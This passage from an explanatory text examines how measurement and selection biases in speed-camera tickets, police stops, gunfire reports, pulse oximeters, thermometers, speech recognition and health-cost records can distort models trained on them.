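A January 2022 analysis of the same camera programme by the news organisation ProPublica seems to contradict this result. Chicago residents received about 3.1 million tickets from speed and red-light cameras between 2015 and 2019. Majority-Black ZIP codes (postal areas) had 27% of the city's households but received 38% of the tickets. That was about four tickets per household, compared with fewer than two in majority-white areas and more than three in majority-Hispanic ones.

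Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. Xu and colleagues compared the number of tickets with the number of drivers on each road, while ProPublica compared it with the number of households because it could not find a reliable count of motorists by ZIP code. A household whose members drive past cameras twice as often as another's will get twice as many tickets, even at the same speeds. Black Chicagoans have longer commutes, and people in poorer Black neighbourhoods often have to drive to reach a supermarket or pharmacy.

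The roads can also differ. In this hypothetical example, each camera tickets Black drivers and other drivers at exactly the same rate:

| Road | Drivers | Black share of drivers | Share ticketed | Tickets to Black drivers | Tickets to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, with few crossings | 10,000 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 20 |
| Narrow and busy | 10,000 | 20% | 0.1% | 2 | 8 |
| Both | 20,000 | 50% | 0.55% | 82 | 28 |

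A researcher who studied each road separately would find no racial gap. Across the two roads together, Black drivers get nearly three times as many tickets per driver as other drivers. Comparing drivers on the same road removes the effect of where they drive, which helps when studying observer bias but leaves out any unfairness in the choice of roads.

The household figures depend heavily on who is driving. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the ticket rate in majority-Black areas rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white areas. Black and Latino workers were much less likely to have jobs they could do from home, so a larger share of them kept driving.

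In July 2022 ProPublica also wrote that wider streets in areas with more Black and Latino residents "seem to contribute to the disparities". It ranked cameras near parks by how many tickets they issued for driving at least 11 mph over the limit. The top ten were all on four-lane roads, and six were in majority-Black census tracts. Of the ten that issued the fewest, eight were on two-lane roads, and only two were in majority-Black tracts.

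Streetsblog Chicago disputed this in *Road widths aren't to blame for Chicago's racial disparities* (2022), after counting the lanes at all 160 speed cameras. In majority-Black tracts, 22 of the 47 cameras (47%) were on roads with four or more lanes, compared with 33 of 59 (56%) in majority-Latino tracts and 33 of 51 (65%) in majority-white tracts. If road width were the main cause of the disparities, one would expect the opposite pattern.

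Streetsblog's count is good evidence that the city didn't single out wide roads in Black neighbourhoods for its cameras. It doesn't settle whether road width contributes to the disparity, because it counts every camera equally and the number of tickets per camera varies widely. In 2020 a camera on a four-lane stretch of West 127th Street, in a majority-Black area, issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit. One on a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, issued five. A few wide, empty roads could therefore produce much of the gap even if the typical camera in a Black neighbourhood is on a narrow street. Streetsblog accepts that vacant lots and a lack of pedestrians give drivers fewer reasons to slow down. Separating these causes would require comparing tickets per passing car on roads of different widths, which neither outlet did.

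The number of tickets also depends on the speed that triggers one, which Chicago lowered in March 2021 from 10 mph over the limit to 6. Rodney Perry, a driver whom ProPublica interviewed, received eight speeding tickets that year, five of them for going 6 or 7 mph over. Under the old threshold, he would have received three for the same driving. A model that used ticket counts to rate drivers would have rated him worse because of a decision by the city council.

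### Speeding tickets in Florida

In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) compared speeding tickets in Florida with drivers' actual speeds, to account for differences in how fast people drove. They used about 19.4 million location readings from 222,838 drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company. Lyft drivers must share their phone's location while working, so their speed can be worked out whether or not an officer saw them. The researchers calculated speed from the distance between readings ten seconds apart, and matched drivers to police records by licence number and time of stop. Compared with white drivers going at the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to get a ticket and paid 23 to 34% more in fines.

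The researchers had to estimate race here too, so they trained a model to predict it from a driver's photograph, name and address. The model learned from the 45.7% of drivers who were registered to vote in Florida and had reported their own race, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Mistakes in the predictions would put some drivers in the wrong group. If those mistakes were unrelated to ticketing, they would make the gap look smaller than it was.

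The researchers tested whether officers ticketed minority drivers more often because those drivers posed a greater risk. They found no significant racial difference in accidents or reoffending and concluded that some officers were acting from prejudice. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for prejudice, since an officer could mistakenly believe that minority drivers are more dangerous. The analysis included only about 1,400 tickets, and Lyft drivers have a professional reason to drive carefully, so the gap among other motorists could be larger or smaller.

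The speed written on a Florida ticket is partly an officer's decision. Econofact reports that more than 30% of drivers stopped by the Florida Highway Patrol got tickets for exactly 9 mph over the limit, while fewer than 1% of tickets were for 8 or 10 mph over. The fine rises by about $75 at 10 mph over, and officers often write down a lower speed to spare drivers the increase. They do this more often for white drivers than for minority drivers. The recorded speed therefore contains observer bias, even though it looks like an instrument reading, and a model trained on it would learn that white speeders were going more slowly than they really were.

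*High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier summary of the Lyft research, describes what happens when others use such records. Car insurers usually raise a driver's premium after a speeding ticket, without considering race. If 1,000 white drivers and 1,000 minority drivers sped equally often and the white drivers got 100 tickets, the minority drivers would get 124 to 133 at the rates in the study. A model trained to predict tickets could predict them accurately and still give the false impression that minority drivers speed more. Deleting race from the data would not correct the tickets, so the insurer would still charge minority drivers more for the same driving.

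Reoffending statistics have a similar problem, as the COMPAS example showed. List and colleagues note that these figures partly measure how closely officers watch a group, and suggest using speed cameras to reduce this selective enforcement.

### Where police look for speeding

Cameras would help less if the bias came from where police look. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, examined this in ten US cities. They compared nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding with telematics data, which record a vehicle's position and speed over time. The telematics data covered about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in 2019 and early 2020.

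For each police beat, the area that a patrol covers, they calculated the share of driving time that people spent at least 15 km/h over the limit. It had almost no relation to the share of residents who were not white (a correlation of 0.04). They then estimated how stops varied with a beat's residents after allowing for driving. Leaving out adjustments for city and year, the model is

expected stops = driving time × exp(*βr* + *γd*)

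Here *r* is the non-white share of residents and *d* is the amount of speeding. If *β* is zero, a beat's racial make-up makes no difference to expected stops at a given level of speeding. *β* averaged 0.34 across the ten cities, so going from a beat that is 25% non-white to one that is 75% non-white, with the same amount of speeding, multiplies expected stops by exp(0.34 × 0.5), or about 1.2.

Cities varied widely around this average. In Mesa, Arizona, *β* was 2.16, which means nearly three times as many stops in the beat with more non-white residents. In Houston it was −1.18, which means about 45% fewer. The Houston result disappeared under a different statistical model, but the general variation between cities held up, including with speed data from another company.

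The variation arises partly because police concentrate on a few places. Across the ten cities, small areas containing 10% of residents accounted for 56 to 76% of speeding stops. In a segregated city, the choice of streets can therefore determine the race of most of the drivers police stop. This selection bias can occur even if every officer treats drivers equally. If Mesa put accurate cameras wherever its police already make stops, the cameras would remove the officers' discretion but keep the selection bias.

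A model trained on speeding stops would learn where police patrol. It would overestimate speeding in Mesa's non-white neighbourhoods and, if the main estimate is right, in Houston's white ones. A developer who applied the same racial correction to both cities would reduce the error in one and increase it in the other.

The telematics data did not include individual drivers' race, so the study cannot show how officers treated the people they saw. Drivers whose trips appear in such data may also be more careful than others. The two records do not always come from the same years. The stops that Cai and colleagues mapped in Mesa date from 2014 to 2016, several years before the trips.

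### Gunfire and emergency calls

When residents hear shots, someone has to decide whether to call 911, the US emergency number. ShotSpotter, a network of microphones, detects loud bangs, uses software to separate gunfire from other noises and locates the shots. *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence* (Carr and Doleac, 2016) compared ShotSpotter's records with 911 calls in Washington, DC, from January 2011 to June 2013. The sensors detected gunfire in 4,483 records, each covering one police district for one hour. Only 982 of those also contained a call reporting shots.

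Some of those calls may have been about other shots, since gunfire is more common at certain times of day. Carr and Doleac therefore estimated how many extra calls each detected incident produced, after allowing for the district, hour, month, year and number of calls at the same hour the day before. They found about 12 extra calls reporting shots for every 100 incidents, ranging from about 9 in one police district to 18 in another.

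False alarms would make people seem less willing to call than they are. Nobody knew how common false alarms were, but employees of seven police departments estimated that, on average, 67% of alerts were real gunfire. If the other third of Washington's alerts were false and nobody called about them, there would still have been only about 19 calls for every 100 real incidents. *Reporting Gunshots*, which surveyed people in Portland, Oregon, supports the general finding without relying on sensors. Only 11.5% of respondents who had heard gunshots called 911. That figure isn't directly comparable with Washington's because the survey counted people rather than shots, and several people may hear the same shot.

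Reporting rates vary between neighbourhoods, which can distort comparisons between them. In *Citizen Responses to Gunfire in St. Louis*, Huebner, Lentz and Schafer (2019) studied 18,538 incidents that sensors detected between 2014 and 2018. About 32% led to a 911 call. Calls were less likely in areas with more Black residents, even after allowing for poverty. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) in the Black share of residents was associated with 20% lower odds of a call. The figure fell to 14% when the researchers also allowed for violent crime and calls to the city's non-emergency line. They suggest that distrust of the police and poorer access to phones may be reasons.

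A model trained on 911 calls would learn a mixture of how often people fire guns and how often their neighbours call the police. A district with 100 gunfire incidents and Washington's lowest reporting rate would produce about nine calls, as would a district with 52 incidents and the highest rate, so the model would rate the two districts as equally dangerous. The sensors would record the difference if they covered both districts and worked equally well in each.

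The choice of record can reverse a conclusion. Carr and Doleac studied curfews for teenagers and found that gunfire detected by sensors increased while a curfew was in force, but 911 calls and crime reports fell. Curfews can leave fewer witnesses on the streets, so there may have been fewer people to report the shots. A city planning system trained to reduce 911 calls could therefore learn to recommend a policy that increased gunfire.

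Installing sensors may also change what people report. *Acoustic gunshot detection systems*, an evaluation in St. Louis, found that residents' calls about gunfire fell by around 30% after the city installed the sensors. Some of the underreporting that researchers find in these areas may therefore be a response to the sensors, perhaps because residents assume the police already know.

Sensors also miss some gunfire. Huebner and colleagues found that some 911 calls about shootings matched no alert, although including those calls did not change their main results. *FY21*, a later evaluation by Mares, Murphy and Maier, counted incidents in the parts of St. Louis with sensors from January 2021 to September 2025. Of these, 46,700 appeared only in sensor alerts and 8,899 appeared only in calls reporting shots. Two of the three authors work for the city's police, and the numbers depend on where the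 department places sensors and how it checks alerts. But each record includes incidents missing from the other, so dropping either would lose information.

### Speeding, danger and harm

The traffic comparisons are good evidence that automation can reduce observer bias. But both the traffic and gunfire comparisons rest on the assumption that the machine's record is better, so they provide little evidence about whether speed or gunfire is the right thing to record.

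Chicago officials justify their cameras as a way to prevent crashes. ProPublica describes a city-commissioned study that found 15% fewer crashes causing death or severe injury than expected in the three years after the cameras were installed. But at 16 of the 101 camera sites, crashes rose markedly above the expected number. The cameras at those 16 sites could have measured speed perfectly and still produced tickets that were a poor guide to whether the sites were getting safer.

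The camera on West 127th Street, the one with 22,389 tickets, is there because a bike trail crosses the road. When ProPublica's reporters watched for half an hour, no cyclist or pedestrian came past, so the tickets may exaggerate the danger. But a 2017 city report found that Black Chicagoans died in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so a high number of tickets in Black neighbourhoods may partly reflect real danger. Deciding between these readings requires data on crashes and on who uses each road, which more accurate speed measurements would not provide.

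Gunfire raises the same difficulty. Mares and colleagues estimate that St. Louis police recorded one gun assault for every 16 shooting incidents that gunfire sensors detected. A model trained on the sensor alerts would learn where people fire guns outdoors, which may not be where they are most likely to shoot someone. Mares and colleagues argue that shots without a victim still matter because they frighten the people who hear them. The alerts may be a reasonable proxy for that fear, but a city that wants to prevent injuries also needs hospital and police records.

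## Sensors tested against a reference standard

Researchers can check whether a machine's record is accurate when they have a *reference standard*, a better and usually more expensive measurement of the same quantity. They measure the same people both ways and see whether the cheaper instrument makes larger errors for some groups. The pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen, is a well-studied example. Its reference standard is a blood sample from an artery. Drawing the sample hurts and takes time, so hospitals rely on the clip for most readings.

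### How a finger clip estimates oxygen

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs light differently depending on whether it is carrying any. *Oxygen saturation* is the percentage of haemoglobin that is, and in healthy people it is usually above 95%. The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. With each heartbeat, fresh arterial blood enters the finger and absorbs a little more light. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb a roughly steady amount. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then it compares the two colours:

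*R* = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) ÷ (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀)

Blood low in oxygen absorbs more red light, so *R* rises as saturation falls. If the pulse changes the red signal by 1.2% and the infrared signal by 2%, *R* is 0.6.

Calculating oxygen saturation from *R* by physics alone would require knowing how far each colour of light had travelled through the finger. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023) explains that manufacturers use a look-up table instead. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers take arterial blood samples, and the manufacturer records the saturation that corresponds to each *R*. A common textbook approximation of such a table is 110 − 25*R*, which gives 95% when *R* is 0.6.

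The table relies on light behaving in every patient's finger as it did in the volunteers'. But melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light and can change its path. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found, in an experiment on live pigs, that the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen when the skin was pigmented. Suppose a patient's saturation falls to 90%, which should raise *R* to 0.8, but pigment holds it at 0.7. The clip will show 92.5%. This error occurs without anyone misjudging the patient, and it will recur at the next reading.

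The choice of volunteers determines how large the error is for each group. Suppose a manufacturer calibrates a clip on eight people with light skin and two with dark skin, and at the same true saturation, signals from dark skin correspond to readings 1.5 points higher than signals from light skin. A table fitted to the average will read 0.3 points too low for light skin and 1.2 points too high for dark skin. With five volunteers in each group, the errors would be 0.75 points each way. A more varied sample spreads the error more evenly, but removing it requires a different optical design or a way for the device to adjust for pigment.

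Volunteers are also healthier than patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, points out that researchers can ethically lower blood oxygen only in healthy people. Those volunteers don't have the anaemia or poor circulation common in intensive care, where an accurate reading matters most.

### What hospital records show

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) drew wide attention to the problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers searched hospital records for *occult hypoxemia*, in which the pulse oximeter shows an acceptable oxygen saturation but the level in arterial blood is dangerously low. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) covered general wards in the Veterans Health Administration, the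 US hospital system for former soldiers. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2022) covered children at a hospital in Michigan. The figures for the 2020 study come from a later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Patients | Paired readings | Occult hypoxemia, white patients | Occult hypoxemia, Black patients |
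|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues | Adults on extra oxygen or in intensive care | Nearly 50,000 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Valbuena and colleagues | Adults on general wards | 30,039 | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Andrist and colleagues | Children, mostly critically ill | 9,023 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The last two studies count a case when the clip reads 92% or more and blood oxygen is below 88%. Sjoding and colleagues counted only clip readings from 92 to 96%, which partly explains why their ratio is so much larger. In the children's study, the racial gap was almost entirely in that range, where the clip missed low oxygen in 13.4% of pairs from white children and 29.3% of pairs from Black children. Above 96%, the figures were 2.5% and 2.6%.

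In ordinary records, the two measurements can be ten minutes apart, and a patient's oxygen can change in that time. But this delay doesn't explain the gap between Black and white patients. When Valbuena and colleagues kept only pairs taken within two minutes of each other, the gap, adjusted for age and illness, rose from 4.0 to 4.6 percentage points.

Selection bias is harder to rule out, because doctors order arterial blood tests for the patients who worry them. On the veterans' wards, they ordered one on fewer than two of every thousand days when a patient had a clip reading, and slightly less often for Black patients. Valbuena and colleagues estimated that the racial gap produced 573,000 extra missed episodes over seven years. That estimate assumes the clip fails as often in patients who never had the blood test as in those who did. The untested patients were probably healthier, so the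 true number may be much lower.

A pulse oximeter's error changes within the same patient, so a doctor can't reliably use one blood test to measure the error and correct every later reading by that amount. Among white veterans whose first oximeter reading and blood test agreed closely, blood oxygen was actually low about 3% of the time when a later oximeter reading was 92%. For Black veterans the estimate was 13%, but there were so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 29%.

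Parr and colleagues pooled 15 such studies, covering 207,464 patients, and found that occult hypoxemia was 67% more common in Black patients than in white patients. They rated every study at moderate risk of bias, often because the records didn't say which device the hospital had used. All 15 also relied on patients' recorded race, although the suspected cause is skin pigment.

### Studies that measured skin tone

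Two large studies have since measured skin pigment with a spectrophotometer, which records the colour of the light that skin reflects. Both used readings planned in advance, with the clip reading and the blood sample taken at the same time.

EquiOx enrolled 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the pulse oximeters typically read 1.7 points too low, in every skin-tone group. Readings were about half a point higher in dark skin than in light skin, so they were closer to the truth for many patients with dark skin. But about a fifth of readings were too high, which is the dangerous direction, and these were more common in patients with dark skin, low oxygen, poor circulation or diabetes. Carolyn Hendrickson, who presented the results, told the American College of Cardiology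 (2025) that readings were much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers used for validation.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of EXAKT, a larger study in 24 English intensive care units. The study tested five cheap models that the National Health Service had sent to Covid patients at home, using 11,018 paired readings from 903 people. Every model read too high when true saturation was low and too low when it was high. At any given saturation, the readings were also 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. This difference partly cancels the error at high saturations and adds to it at low ones, so an oximeter can be more accurate on average for dark skin and still be more dangerous.

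A shift of 1.5 points can matter near a threshold, as the traffic camera's 2 km/h error did for the van driver. The home scheme told people to seek medical help at 94% or below. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 92% and their readings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the readings average 92.5%, about 23% of them will be above 94% and won't prompt a call for help. If they average 94%, half of them will be above 94%.

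Martin and colleagues found that when true blood oxygen saturation was 92% or lower, the worst pulse oximeter model read above 94% in 62% of cases for dark skin and 27% for light skin. Across the five models tested, the rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin. Patients with light skin got more false alarms. These were cheap home devices tested on very ill people, so the rates may not apply to hospital equipment or to people at home.

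The two studies confirm that pigment raises the readings. They found an average difference of 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is similar to or a little smaller than the difference in hospital records (0.8 points for the children and 1.7 for the veterans). The studies don't support the simpler claim that oximeters are less accurate overall for people with dark skin.

*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 prospective clinical studies, nine of which reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of these nine had 400 participants, but only one of them had dark skin, so the study could not have detected such an inaccuracy. Better devices may be less affected by skin tone. According to Sleep Review, the manufacturer Masimo announced that its technology had missed no cases of low oxygen in 50 intensive care patients of varying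 skin tones. But with only 50 patients, a true miss rate of up to about 6% is plausible, and Parr and colleagues' pooled estimate for white patients was 6.4%.

The difference between race and skin tone also matters when correcting the readings. EquiOx classed 21% of its patients as Black but only 14% as having dark skin. Hendrickson told Healio (2025) that the trial tested a hypothesis about pigment, not race. A correction based on race would adjust a light-skinned Black patient's reading too much and a dark-skinned South Asian patient's too little. But *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out that hospitals don't routinely measure or record skin tone, so a developer working from medical records can usually correct only by race.

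### When the readings train a model

An error in a model's inputs can do less harm than the same error in its training signal. In *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values*, Ren, Zupetic and colleagues (2022) trained models on about 20,000 episodes of mechanical ventilation at a Boston hospital. The inputs were the clip's reading and two ventilator settings, and the training signal was the oxygen level in arterial blood. Because the signal came from the reference standard, the models could learn the clip's average error, but not its error for a particular patient, since none of the three inputs carries information about skin. Two patients with the same reading and settings get the same estimate, even if pigment has raised one of the readings.

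Ren and colleagues tested their models separately on Black and white patients, and the models beat older formulas for the same task in both groups. This supports using the models over the formulas, but it doesn't show whether the models make larger errors in one group. They could do so and still beat a poor formula in both.

The error is harder to avoid when the pulse oximeter supplies the training signal. Sleep clinics measure the severity of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops at night, partly by counting the disturbances that lower blood oxygen by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes an analysis by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues of two large US studies. They identified breathing disturbances from airflow and checked how many came with a 4% drop on the oximeter. The proportion was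 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. They found no comparable gap when they scored severity by the heart's response to each disturbance.

Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have 30 disturbances an hour. If half of the white patient's disturbances are counted, the score is 15, the usual threshold for moderate apnea. If the proportion counted is 21% lower for the Black patient, the score is about 12, which is mild. A model trained on those scores would learn to classify the Black patient's apnea as mild, and it would appear accurate when tested against more scores of the same kind. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was significantly associated with later cardiovascular disease or death, but the oxygen-based scores were not. This is evidence that the oxygen-based score was missing real illness.

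A reward can carry the same error. Suppose a system learning to adjust a ventilator earns 1 point for every minute the clip reads between 92% and 96%. Two patients have a true saturation of 90%, but the clip reads 90% on the first and 92% on the second. The system earns nothing for the first patient until it supplies more oxygen, but it earns a point a minute for leaving the second patient's settings alone.

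Oximeter readings can also affect records that don't contain them. Parr and colleagues cite studies of Covid patients that associated the oximeters' unequal performance with differences between Black and white patients in who received extra oxygen and certain drugs. A model trained to predict which patients doctors treat would learn from those decisions. Removing the oximeter readings from its inputs wouldn't help, because they had already influenced the doctors.

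### Three decades of slow correction

Valbuena and colleagues note that researchers had reported racial differences in oximeter accuracy as early as 1990. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on groups in which at least two people or 15%, whichever was larger, had dark skin.

Few manufacturers appear to have followed this advice. In a study described by Sleep Review, Kadija Ferryman and colleagues searched 767 public FDA clearance summaries for 17 words about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Such words appeared in 4.1% of the summaries from before the recommendation and in 25% of those from 2016 to 2024. The count is only a rough guide to how companies tested their devices, since a company could have tested a varied group without saying so in its summary, or mentioned race without testing properly.

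A company could also follow the advice and still sell a biased device, because of how regulators measure accuracy. The usual figure, called A_RMS, combines systematic error with noise:

A_RMS = √(bias² + precision²)

Here *precision* is the standard deviation of the errors, so a larger number is worse. A clip with a precision of 2 points and no bias scores 2.0. If it also reads 1.5 points too high for everyone, it scores 2.5. Both scores are within a limit of 3, the upper end of what the FDA has accepted. In a mixed group of volunteers, an error affecting only a few people would raise the score even less. Martin and colleagues point out that the international standard makes this problem worse because it requires observations from only ten people and has no requirement on skin tone.

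The FDA moved only slightly faster after the 2020 study. It issued a safety warning in February 2021, held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and published draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. Under the draft, manufacturers would test at least 150 people, measure their skin tone with an instrument as well as a colour chart, and report how much the error varies with skin tone. The draft would still allow a 1.5-point difference in error between very light and very dark skin. Martin and colleagues found differences of about that size or smaller, but also large gaps in how often oximeters missed hypoxemia. They suggest that stricter limits may be needed.

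The recommendations are not final, and they would not be legally binding even if they were. The FDA's plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, listed the oximeter document as still in development. In October 2026, the agency moved the document up to its second tier of priorities for the following year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA publishes documents in that tier if it has the resources.

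This history gives some support to the view that automation hides bias. A nurse who reads 94% on a screen can't tell which volunteers were used to calibrate the device, and hospitals kept using the devices for thirty years after the first reports of the error. But specialists knew about the error, and weak regulation kept the devices in use as much as ignorance did. Specialists could also trace the error to a physical cause and a calibration procedure, which would be much harder to do for bias in a doctor's impression of how ill someone looks.

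### Forehead thermometers and speech recognition

Similar tests have found unequal errors in other automatic instruments. Many hospitals take temperatures with a scanner that senses infrared radiation from the forehead. *Racial Differences in Detection of Fever Using Temporal vs Oral Temperature Measurements in Hospitalized Patients* (Bhavani, Wiley and colleagues, 2022) compared this scanner with an oral thermometer in 4,375 patients. In white patients, the two methods found fever at about the same rate, 10.8% with the scanner and 10.2% by mouth. In Black patients, the scanner found fever in 10.1% and the oral thermometer in 13.2%. Someone with only the scanner's data would see almost no gap between the groups and have no reason to suspect an error.

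Companies can use text produced by speech recognition programs to train other models. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The programs averaged 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. On short phrases with identical wording, the error rate was still nearly twice as high for Black speakers, so vocabulary and grammar could not be the whole cause. The programs were also having trouble with pronunciation, probably because developers had trained them on too little Black speech, much as a manufacturer might calibrate an oximeter on too few people with dark skin.

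The reference standard for speech is a transcript that a person typed, and people also transcribe some groups of speakers less accurately than others. When Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia on recordings of African American English, the reporters got something wrong in about 40% of the sentences, although their certification required 95% accuracy. A researcher who used their transcripts as the standard could count a program's correct transcription as an error.

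Arterial blood is a far better standard, but doctors collect it almost entirely from people ill enough to be in hospital. Parr and colleagues found no eligible studies of oximeter accuracy from outpatient clinics, so the size of the error is least certain for people who use oximeters at home. For apnea severity, Azarbarzin's group had no single definitive measurement, so they compared several imperfect ones with later illness and deaths. Developers who train models on health need or the helpfulness of an answer have the same problem or a worse one, because no laboratory test can measure either.

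## Models trained on hospital and billing records

US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to some patients with complicated illnesses. Because this help is expensive, the systems use commercial software to predict who needs it most. Its developers had to choose a measure in the records to stand in for health need, and they commonly chose how much a patient would cost the following year. Insurers record spending carefully, and nobody has to judge how ill a patient looks. But a bill exists only if a patient reached a doctor and the doctor decided to test or treat them.

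### Cost as a stand-in for health need

Health systems apply software of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program. They had its inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

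The program used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the extra help. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was *calibrated*, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score *R* had the same average outcome *Y*:

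E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

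Both results can hold because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A program that predicts cost correctly will therefore score a Black patient below an equally ill white patient. Everyone in the data had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

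The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when researchers compare people who are equally ill. Because Black patients were sicker, they cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients.

To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is more than a developer could expect to achieve, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance. It also counted every chronic condition equally, so an underactive thyroid weighed as much as heart failure.

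### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
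| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others, so a developer looking only at accuracy could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Kleinberg and his co-authors had this kind of experiment in mind when they argued that algorithms make discrimination easier to trace. In this case, the gap could be traced to one decision about what to predict.

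The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Human review at the end of an automated process is a common safeguard, but these doctors chose from a list that the program had already ordered by cost.

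Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is some of the best evidence that people can correct bias in automatically collected records with little effort once they know its source, although the teams measured success by chronic conditions, which are close to the health measure they had added to the label.

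The bias had still gone unnoticed in a leading commercial product. In 2019 Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits for "a parity of predictions" before using a product on patients. But the result of such an audit depends on which outcome it checks. This program would have passed an audit based on cost, the measure the Society of Actuaries used when it evaluated the ten most widely used programs, including this one.

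### How a diagnosis gets into the record

Diagnoses also depend on earlier decisions, though they look like a better label than cost. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned that because health data measure both a model's inputs and its outcomes imperfectly, a model can reproduce or even magnify errors in human judgment.

A stroke appears in a hospital's records only if the patient comes in, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders a scan, and someone enters the diagnosis code. Suppose two groups of equal size each have 100 strokes. In group A, 90 people come to the hospital and doctors recognise 90% of the strokes, so the records show 81. In group B, 80 come in and doctors recognise 70%, so the records show 56. A model trained on these records would predict about 30% less risk for group B. If doctors then use the model to decide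 whom to scan, they will scan fewer people in group B and record even fewer of its strokes, so the model can magnify the original error.

*A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage* reports that women, rural residents, older Medicare patients, and Black and Hispanic people are less likely to have a stroke diagnosed early enough for treatment. Diagnosis also depends on whether the doctor believes the patient. Obermeyer and colleagues cite psychological research in which doctors perceived Black patients' pain tolerance differently.

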